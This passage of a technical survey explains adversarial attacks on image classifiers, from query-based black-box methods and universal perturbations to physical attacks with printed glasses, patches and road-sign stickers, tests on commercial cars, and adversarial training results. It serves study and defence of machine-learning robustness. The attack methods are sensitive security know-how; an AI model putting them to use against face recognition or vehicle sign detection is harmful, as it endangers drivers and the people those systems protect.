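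Their best-known target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks on data its customers uploaded. One surrogate started from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The surrogates were only 81% and 67% accurate, but images made by attacking them with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.3 fooled MetaMind's model 84.24% and 78.72% of the time. Evidently, a surrogate doesn't have to be accurate if it is sensitive to the same changes as the target.

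The researchers then attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries, a simple linear surrogate produced images that fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. The Google result is more informative because Google did not reveal what kind of model it used, while the documentation showed that Amazon's was also linear. A follow-up paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), presents the two attacks as examples of transfer between different types of model.

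Papernot and colleagues trained all three models themselves by uploading MNIST to the services, though the results are often cited as attacks on commercial classifiers. The targets were weak by MNIST standards, with accuracies between 92% and 95%, and the budget was large. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes the Google service in this test, which learns from the customer's data, from Google's Cloud Vision, which is already trained on Google's own data.

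The surrogate's architecture also mattered more than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they call its effect limited. In a local test with a perturbation budget of 0.4, adversarial examples made on a surrogate with the target's own architecture fooled the target 76% of the time. With eight other architectures, the rate was between 43% and 66%.

### Walking along the decision boundary

Labels also allow an attack on the target itself, without any surrogate. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, reversed the usual order by starting with an image that the model already gets wrong and moving it towards the original. Their Boundary Attack works like this:

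1. Start from random noise that the model labels differently from the original. For a targeted attack, start from a real image of the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise go back.
5. Adjust the step sizes and repeat until the steps towards the original shrink to almost nothing.

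The program uses the sideways steps to check its step size. Up close, the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of these random steps should land on the side where the model misclassifies the image. If far fewer do, the program shortens the steps.

On ResNet-50, the final perturbations were slightly larger than DeepFool's and smaller than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack at its default settings. Reaching them took about 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients. An attacker who can accept a larger perturbation needs far fewer queries. In one targeted example, the image looked clearly like a cat after about 10,000 queries, although the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

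Brendel and colleagues also fooled two models from the image-recognition company Clarifai, one that identified brands and one that identified celebrities. Most of the perturbations had a mean squared change between 0.001 and 0.01. This is a typical change of 8 to 25 steps out of 255, so the noise was visible in some of the images. The mean squared change on the ImageNet networks was about 0.0000001.

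The Boundary Attack learns nothing from a step it rejects, except that it should go back. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used every answer to estimate the direction of the gradient. Their attack first finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between an image with the wrong label and the original. It then tries about 100 small random steps u from that point and computes

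average of φ(u) · u

where φ(u) is +1 if the label is still wrong after the step and −1 if the step restores the correct label. Suppose an image has two pixel values and the wrong label lies in the direction (1, 0). The steps (0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, −0.28) keep the wrong label, and (−0.6, 0.8) restores the correct one. Reversing the last step and averaging all three gives (0.79, −0.16), which is close to the right direction. The attack moves the image that way, halving the step if the label reverts, and then returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original.

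Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two attacks on ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median L2 size of the perturbation.

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Boundary Attack, chosen label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
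| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

An L2 size of 9.75 means that each colour value typically changes by about 6 steps out of 255, and 2.30 means about 1.5 steps. Targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label, need many more queries. Their perturbations were larger after 20,000 queries than those of untargeted attacks after 1,000.

Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time. At that rate, 1.2 million queries take 11 hours and 1,000 take about half a minute. A service could also notice a customer who sends thousands of nearly identical images. A trained surrogate has an advantage here, because the attacker queries the service only to train it and can then use it to attack any number of images.

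Researchers have continued to reduce the number of queries these attacks need. *ADBA* (2024) compares pairs of directions by roughly estimating where each crosses the decision boundary. It outperformed four earlier label-only attacks on six ImageNet models.

### Using the model's scores

Probabilities reveal more than labels because they show whether a change has brought the image closer to an error. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used them to run Carlini and Wagner's attack without access to the gradient. They estimated the gradient one pixel value at a time:

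gᵢ ≈ (f(x with value i raised by h) − f(x with value i lowered by h)) / 2h

Here f measures how far the attack is from succeeding, and h is 0.0001. Each estimate takes two queries. An image for Inception v3 has 268,203 values, so a single full gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

ZOO therefore updates only 128 values at a time. It also searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, and enlarges it to fit the photograph. Within a limit of 384,000 queries, it fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs. The average L2 change was 1.20, about three times that of the white-box attack. This method failed on a photograph of a bagel, so the researchers gradually refined the coarse grid and concentrated on the pixels that had changed most. After about 3.9 million queries, the network labelled the bagel as a grand piano.

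On MNIST, ZOO fooled the target on every image when any wrong label counted as success. Surrogates trained by Papernot's method succeeded on at most 40.6%, about half the rate reported for MetaMind's model, so the surrogate attack depends heavily on its target. However, ZOO as tested works only on a model that accepts unrounded numbers, because it uses changes of 0.0001. That is about a fortieth of one step out of 255, too small for an ordinary image file to store.

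Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dispensed with gradient estimates altogether. Successful L-infinity attacks usually move nearly every pixel value by the full budget, so their method only has to choose between up and down. It changes whole squares of pixels because convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to them:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering its colour values by the full budget at random.
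2. Pick a square at a random position.
3. For each of the three colours, raise or lower the whole square by the full budget, again at random.
4. Query the model. Keep the change if it narrows the gap between the score of the correct label and the highest other score.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes.

If the squares cover 5% of a 224 by 224 image at first, their sides are 50 pixels long. The method halves the area eight times over 10,000 queries, which reduces the sides to 3 pixels. Each attempt takes only one query. On ImageNet networks, the Square Attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best previous attack of its kind. In some standard tests it even succeeded more often than white-box attacks, which is possible because a gradient can lead an attack to a poor local maximum. (What such a result may reveal about a defence is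 a matter for the section on checking robustness claims.)

### One perturbation for many images

A perturbation may also transfer from one image to another. In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient always points along the weights, so the fast gradient sign method produces the same pattern for every image, with only its sign depending on the class. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their linear classifier of 3s and 7s, they were therefore adding one pattern to every image of one digit and subtracting it from every image of the other.

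In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal perturbations, single patterns that make a neural network misclassify most natural images they are added to. Their program goes through a set of photographs and tests the current pattern on each. Whenever the pattern fails, the DeepFool algorithm computes the smallest addition that would make it work, and the program adds this and shrinks the result to fit a size limit. The finished pattern also works on photographs outside the set and, less reliably, on networks with other architectures. An attacker can compute it once and then add it to any image without querying the target model.

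Chen, Zhang and colleagues took the result as a sign that attacks can transfer between images as well as between models. Goodfellow's group had already argued that a perturbation's direction matters more than the exact point it reaches, and so expected perturbations to work on more than one image.

### Why do adversarial examples transfer?

The same argument helps explain transfer between models. But Goodfellow and colleagues also noticed that different models often give an altered image the same wrong label. They suggested that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data, and that this classifier changes little when it is trained on different samples of that data.

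To test this, they altered MNIST digits to fool a deep maxout network, then ran the altered digits through a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network, which is far from linear. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%.

The difference supports the linear explanation, but 54.3% is high for a model meant to be the contrast. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network also behaves partly like a linear one, since it agreed with softmax almost as often (53.6%). The agreement may also have simpler causes. Models may confuse the same pairs of digits because those digits look alike, and each model may tend towards a few wrong labels. MetaMind's classifier, for example, labelled most digits as 4s or 8s as Papernot's group increased the budget. Goodfellow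 and colleagues say that their hypothesis does not explain all of the shared errors.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered each training image until a network gave it a chosen label, then relabelled the image to match. A photograph that still showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these images, nearly all of which a person would call mislabelled. It still classified ordinary test images correctly far more often than chance.

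Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain patterns that people don't notice but that help tell cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. They called these patterns non-robust features because a small perturbation can add or remove them. Networks trained on similar photographs learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that adds the patterns for "cat" can fool all of these networks. This would explain why Szegedy's networks shared weaknesses without sharing any training images.

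The online journal Distill published several replies. Eric Wallace argued that the experiment was one case of a more general effect, in which a network learns from another network's mistakes. He trained networks on unperturbed images that another model had mislabeled, keeping the wrong labels, and these networks also did well on ordinary images. The new network's success in the original experiment therefore does not prove that the perturbations hold useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that hardly transferred, and a network trained on them learned almost nothing about ordinary images. This suggests that at least some adversarial examples are quirks of a single network. His result limits the theory of Ilyas and colleagues but is consistent with its account of transfer, because the examples that taught a new network almost nothing also rarely fooled other models.

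## Testing on printed images, objects and deployed products

The attacks described so far set pixel values directly. An attacker who can only alter an object in front of a camera has less control, because the image also depends on distance, angle, light, the camera's sensor and how accurately a printer reproduces colours. Any of these can wipe out a perturbation that changes pixel values by only a few steps out of 255. The attacker usually can't choose the background either.

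### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues printed ordinary and attacked ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the resulting images through Inception v3, the network they had used to compute the attacks. They held the phone roughly straight in front of the page in normal indoor light. Codes in the corners of each page let a program crop and straighten the images. The table shows the percentage of images that the network classified correctly at a budget of 16/255, with a different random set of 102 images for each attack.

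| Attack | Attacked, digital file | Attacked, photographed | Unaltered, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign) | 36.3 | 36.4 | 79.8 |
| Basic iterative | 28.4 | 49.0 | 72.9 |
| Iterative, least likely label | 1.0 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

The attack that was most effective on digital images was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues explain that iterative attacks rely on finer patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. In simulations, changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the iterative ones.

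The researchers also tried printing only images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence in digital form. With this selection, printing and photographing undid the one-step attack in 5.1% of cases instead of 12.5%, but undid the basic iterative attack in 60.0% of cases instead of 40.4%. High confidence on the digital file therefore did not reliably predict whether an attack would work in print.

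These attacks did not account for the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with attacks that compute the loss from the network's predictions on photographs of the prints. Accuracy fell to zero in many cases, at perturbation limits between 2/255 and 16/255, though the test used only six images. Distortion from printing was the main obstacle to the attacks.

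### The moving-camera objection

A car's camera sees a road sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this variation would make the attacks of the time fail. They used YOLO, a detector, which has to find objects in a whole scene, while a classifier only labels the image it receives. They attacked 100 cropped photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The table shows the percentage of signs that YOLO detected.

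| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65 | 28 |
| One-step attack | 57 | 29 |
| Iterative attack | 29 | 27 |
| L-BFGS attack | 34 | 33 |

The iterative attack more than halved detection at 0.5 m but made almost no difference at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and labelled it correctly in the rest. A car that takes a majority vote over many frames would therefore still recognise the sign.

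But distance doesn't always weaken an attack. Lu and colleagues also printed 30 signs altered to fool a separate sign classifier. With the one-step attack, the classifier recognized 47% of them at 0.5 m and 7% at 1.5 m, compared with 67% and 30% of unaltered signs. They suggest that the patterns were coarser and so showed up better from further away. Their attacks were designed for a single fixed view, and they asked whether anyone could make examples that work under most viewing conditions.

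### Optimising over random views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of attacking one image, it attacks the average result over many random versions of it. Let t be a random transformation, such as a rotation followed by a change in brightness. The attacker looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

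average over t of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here d measures the visible colour difference between the altered and original images after the same transformation, and λ sets how much that difference counts against the attack. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a target label and a range for each transformation.
2. Draw a random set of transformations.
3. Apply each one to the current image and compute the expression in brackets.
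4. Average the results and compute the gradient of the average with respect to the image, working back through the transformations.
5. Move the image a small step in the direction that raises the average, and clip it to valid pixel values.
6. Return to step 2 with new transformations until the attack succeeds on most of them.
7. Test the result on transformations that the optimisation did not use.

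Suppose an attacker can change one pixel value by a and another by b, each by at most 1 in either direction. The change adds 3a − b to the score for the wrong label when the image is seen from close up, and −a + 2b when it is seen from far away. The classifier makes an error if the score rises by more than 0.8. An attacker who considers only the close view chooses (1, −1), which adds 4 close up but −3 from far away. The average of the two score changes has gradient (1, 0.5), so an attacker who considers both views chooses (1, 1). This adds 2 close up and 1 from far away, which is enough to cause an error in both views.

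For a solid object, the attacker controls the texture, which is the colour pattern on the object's surface. The transformation includes rendering the object from a random viewpoint. Once the viewpoint is fixed, every pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues included in their transformations every rotation, lighting from half to double the normal brightness, camera noise and errors in each printed colour.

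They then 3D-printed a turtle designed to make Inception v3 classify it as a rifle, and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and was right in 10. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

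This shows that a changing viewpoint is not a reliable defence, but it only partly answers Lu's objection. The optimisation covered every angle, but the furthest distance was only 20% greater than the nearest. A wider range generally requires a more visible perturbation, and the perturbation is not guaranteed to work outside the range the attacker chose.

### Glasses, patches and stickers

An attacker can often alter only part of what the camera sees. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) restricted the perturbation to a pair of eyeglass frames and allowed large changes there. They optimised the pattern over a set of photographs and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. Each colour's penalty is the product of its distances from all the printable colours, so it is zero for a colour the printer can match. If a printer can produce only the greys 0.1,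 0.5 and 0.9, the penalty for 0.3 is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024.

Three of the researchers wore the printed frames in front of face-recognition networks, including two the team had trained, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. All three avoided recognition at least 80% of the time. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts and a woman passed as a male colleague in 88%, but another man passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. Sharif and colleagues also report impersonation against a commercial face-recognition system whose internals they did not know.

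The glasses work only for the person they were made for. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues made a sticker, or patch, that works in almost any scene. They used expectation over transformation, randomly varying the background photograph as well as the patch's position, size and rotation. They trained one patch against five ImageNet networks. When they put the printed patch on a table beside a banana, one of these networks went from 97% confidence in "banana" to 99% confidence in "toaster". A picture of a real toaster was much less effective at the same size.

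Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier must give one label to a scene with several objects, so it learns to pick the most prominent one. A person still sees a banana and an odd sticker. The patch also worked on a third-party phone app that they had not trained it against, but only when it filled much of the picture.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues altered road signs to fool image classifiers. They optimised the perturbation over real photographs of a stop sign as well as simulated changes, because simulations can miss physical effects. They first let it cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, to find the areas where the classifier was most sensitive. They then recomputed it for stickers in those areas. The table shows how often two classifiers they had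 built classified the stop sign as a chosen speed limit sign.

| Training signs | Alteration | Stationary camera (%) | Moving car (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Printed poster over the whole sign | 100 | 100 |
| US | Stickers resembling graffiti | 66.67 | – |
| US | Black and white stickers | 100 | 84.8 |
| German, with US stop signs | Black and white stickers | 80 | 87.5 |

The stationary tests used 15 combinations of angle and distance (5 to 40 feet). In the driving tests, the car started about 250 feet away and travelled at up to 20 mph, and the classifier classified every tenth frame. A majority vote over those frames would still have given the wrong answer.

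But the researchers cropped the sign out of each image by hand before classifying it, which removes much of the effect of distance. With partly random crops, the stickers caused the first classifier to output the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases and to make some error in 90%. For the second classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%.

Lu and colleagues had tested a detector, which gets no such help. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) made this point using data that the stop-sign team had shared. Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the four researchers behind the original objection, published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They fooled both YOLO and another standard detector, Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects, but needed large perturbations, so detectors were harder to attack than classifiers.

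### Tests on commercial cars

Most of these trials used laboratory models whose internals the attacker knew. A deployed product may use a model the attacker doesn't know, combine many video frames and apply its own rules.

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a Tesla Model S by Keen Security Lab, a security team at the Chinese company Tencent. The team had full control of the car's Autopilot computer, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier on Security. It used optimisation to make an image that turned on the automatic wipers, and it placed stickers on the road that led the car into the oncoming lane. Leftlane News reports that the team at first found the lane recognition robust, then misled it with three small stickers.

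Tesla replied that the wiper test used a television directly in front of the windscreen, which no driver would encounter, Electrek reports. According to InsideEVs, it also called the lane attack unrealistic and said it expected drivers to take over if the car failed to recognise a lane. The criticism of the television test is fair, but an outsider could put stickers on a road, and relying on the driver does not make lane recognition more robust. The team also steered the car with a gamepad, but they did this through an ordinary computer break-in that did not involve adversarial examples.

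*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs, made without access to the car's model, consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. But results from one car may not apply to others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, giving five combinations of car and sign. The team tried three published attacks on each combination, with two surrogate models per attack.

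Of these 30 tests, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded every time, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which measured transfer between academic models. One of the three attacks fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper but none of these four. Three runs can't rule out occasional success, since an attack that works 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing three times in a row.

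Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory of signs may be a major reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted to it. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while one that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each of five distances, it has about a 3% chance of hiding a sign throughout the approach, but about a 97% chance of making a false one appear.

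Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that failed had it. The tests on cars also covered only hiding attacks, which by this argument are harder to carry out, so they may understate the danger from false signs. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, and for four of those brands they tested only one model.

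### Does anyone attack this way for gain?

Researchers carried out all these trials. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics, which is why security staff have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

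They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent websites. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples. Most of the phishing pages the researchers examined looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that had been around for decades. People evade classifiers for gain, but nothing in these pages suggests that attackers need gradients to do it.

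The effort required is a likely reason. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the field and needed 320 and 608 queries respectively. Deployed systems can also make it harder to carry out attacks that need many queries. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, where the first layers are meant to block attacks at scale and the final verdict comes after a delay. Knocking over a road sign, as the attacker does in Gilmer and colleagues' example, takes even less effort.

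Lists of "real-world" attacks need careful reading because they can include research done without malice. The AI Incident Database, for example, includes the Tencent team's statement about its Tesla research, which harmed nobody. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases drawn mainly from another catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, and needed a separate category for attacks that academics had carried out without malice. More recent statements that no attacker uses gradients may also repeat an earlier claim rather than add evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim.

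The lack of reports is good evidence that such attacks are not a common cause of visible harm, but much weaker evidence that they never happen, because a misread sign or an unrecognised face looks like an ordinary error, and a company that discovers an attack may keep quiet. If each attack had a 1% chance of reaching a public catalogue, there would still be a 5% chance of finding no reports after about 300 attacks. Nobody knows the true chance, and Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove their claim. Past reports also can't show what attackers would do if the simpler tricks stopped working.

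## Training a classifier to resist perturbations

The most common way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples as the classifier learns and trains it to label them correctly. Szegedy's group tried this in 2013, but the optimisation they used to generate the examples was too slow to repeat for every training image. The fast gradient sign method made adversarial training practical because each attack needs only one gradient.

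### Training on one-step attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on unaltered and attacked images together. For each image x with correct label y, they minimised

α · J(x, y) + (1 − α) · J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y)

where J is the loss. They set α to 0.5, which gives both terms equal weight, and saw no need to try other values. The program recomputes the perturbations throughout training, so they always target the network's current weights.

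On MNIST, training on adversarial examples cut a maxout network's error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped. The network still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely give the network a difficult image to learn from.

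Adversarial training also reduced errors on unaltered digits. A larger version of the network overfitted under ordinary training and got 1.14% of them wrong. Five runs with adversarial training averaged 0.782% error, which was not statistically different from the best earlier result for comparable models (0.79%).

### How one-step training goes wrong

The 17.9% error rate was measured with the same attack that the network trained on. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, showed how misleading such a test can be. They trained Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs altered by the fast gradient sign method. The trained network classified 76.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of attacked ones. Accuracy under attack should never exceed accuracy on unaltered images, because a competent attacker could leave an image alone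 whenever altering it would help the classifier.

Kurakin and colleagues called the cause label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation in one predictable step, so the network can learn to identify the label from the perturbation. Label leaking disappeared when they used an attack that targets the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table shows the accuracy of networks with and without this kind of adversarial training, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

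| Attack | Ordinary training (%) | One-step adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| One step, least likely label | 27.2 | 74.5 |
| Basic iterative | 26.4 | 23.5 |
| Iterative, least likely label | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The training gave almost complete protection against the one-step attack and practically none against attacks with many steps. The earlier example with two pixel values shows how this can happen. In that example, the loss is −0.3 after a full step but reaches 2.3 elsewhere within the budget, so there would be no error to correct when training on the one-step image alone.

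The failure can also happen suddenly, midway through training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls this catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops to 0%, even on the training images. Developers can detect it by running PGD on a small batch during training, and stop when accuracy collapses. Without such a check, one-step training ended at 0.00% robust accuracy in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), compared with 50.48% for training with ten-step PGD.

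Starting the single step from a random point helps to a limited extent. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* explains that a random start makes the perturbation shorter on average, which keeps it where the linear approximation is more accurate. Random starts help less at larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255, one-step training with random starts reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step training.

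The problem persists in newer methods. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports results on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. At the largest of four budgets, a one-step method called N-FGSM had 0.00% accuracy under attack, and ten-step training reached only 4.13%.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues stated the aim of adversarial training as a single problem. If θ stands for the network's weights, the task is to find

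min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every value of δ between −ε and ε

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the perturbation δ that does the most damage to one image. The outer minimum is the defender's, choosing weights that keep this damage low on average. One-step training solves the inner problem badly. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead:

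1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each one with PGD from a random start, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

Step 4 treats the perturbations as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this simplification when the loss function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

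Training used 40-step attacks on MNIST and 7-step attacks on CIFAR-10, and produced the two networks that kept 89.3% and 45.8% accuracy, respectively, in the PGD tests described earlier. Kurakin and colleagues had gained nothing from multi-step training on ImageNet and suspected that it needed much larger models. Mądry's experiments support the idea that size matters, since small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label.

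Multi-step training has a slower, less drastic form of overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. The network's robust accuracy on test images peaked just after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, then declined as training continued. This suggests that more training images might help.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

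RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with AutoAttack and lowers a model's score if a stronger attack is found. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 entries at a budget of 8/255. WideResNets are wide convolutional networks, and the two numbers after the name are the depth and width.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
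| 2017 | Mądry's, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The two entries from 2020 come from the same paper and use the same architecture, so the 8.7-point gain between them is good evidence that extra data helps. The 2023 entry used half as many synthetic images as the 2021 entry but did better, with images made by a better generator. Network size also matters. Using the same 100 million synthetic images, the 2021 team reached 58.50% with a small ResNet-18, 63.38% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% with the WideResNet-70-16.

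*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the 2024 network in first place in June 2026. In July, Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that no model on the leaderboard was newer than 2024. A variant called MeanSparse scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but only 73.10% under a stronger attack.

Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. The best CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66% at the same budget. On ImageNet, where the budget is only 4/255, Bunzel reports 62.12% for the top entry. This figure may be too high, because that entry is also a MeanSparse model, and the stronger attack lowered the accuracy of the MeanSparse entries on the two CIFAR leaderboards by 2 to 3 points.

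In 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported 76.63% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, using a network of simulated oscillators that start in random states. The paper warns against comparing this with RobustBench scores, because a randomised network has to be tested with a different attack.

### How far can scale go?

The 2024 record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted a formula for the loss:

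L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and the other symbols are constants (this α is unrelated to the one in Goodfellow's mixture). Increasing N shrinks the first term and increasing D shrinks the second, but E remains no matter how large N and D become. Bartoldson and colleagues also let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

The formula implied that the 2023 record-holder was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point more than the record-holder.

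It also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The record network took a little over 10²¹ operations. Extrapolating across nine orders of magnitude is unreliable, but relying on scale alone would be impractical even if the estimate were far off.

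To find out why a limit might exist, three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record network. They judged 727 of them invalid, meaning the image no longer clearly showed its original class. For 39% of these, most of the human raters chose the same wrong class as the network. If people labeled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

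Three raters from the research team are too few to estimate that number precisely, and its closeness to the prediction may be partly luck. But the invalid images are still a problem for the benchmark. If people misread an altered image too, it isn't an adversarial example, and a classifier shouldn't be penalized for getting it wrong. Without the 727 images, the record network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

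### The price of robustness

Adversarial training reduced clean errors on MNIST, and Kurakin's one-step version lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by less than a percentage point. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works like other methods against overfitting, which help when training data are scarce. Training against stronger attacks usually lowers clean accuracy more. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary classifiers. The gaps in the table are averages in percentage points.

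| Images and budget | Robust models | Gap to ordinary model of same or similar design | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 17.88 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 29.47 |

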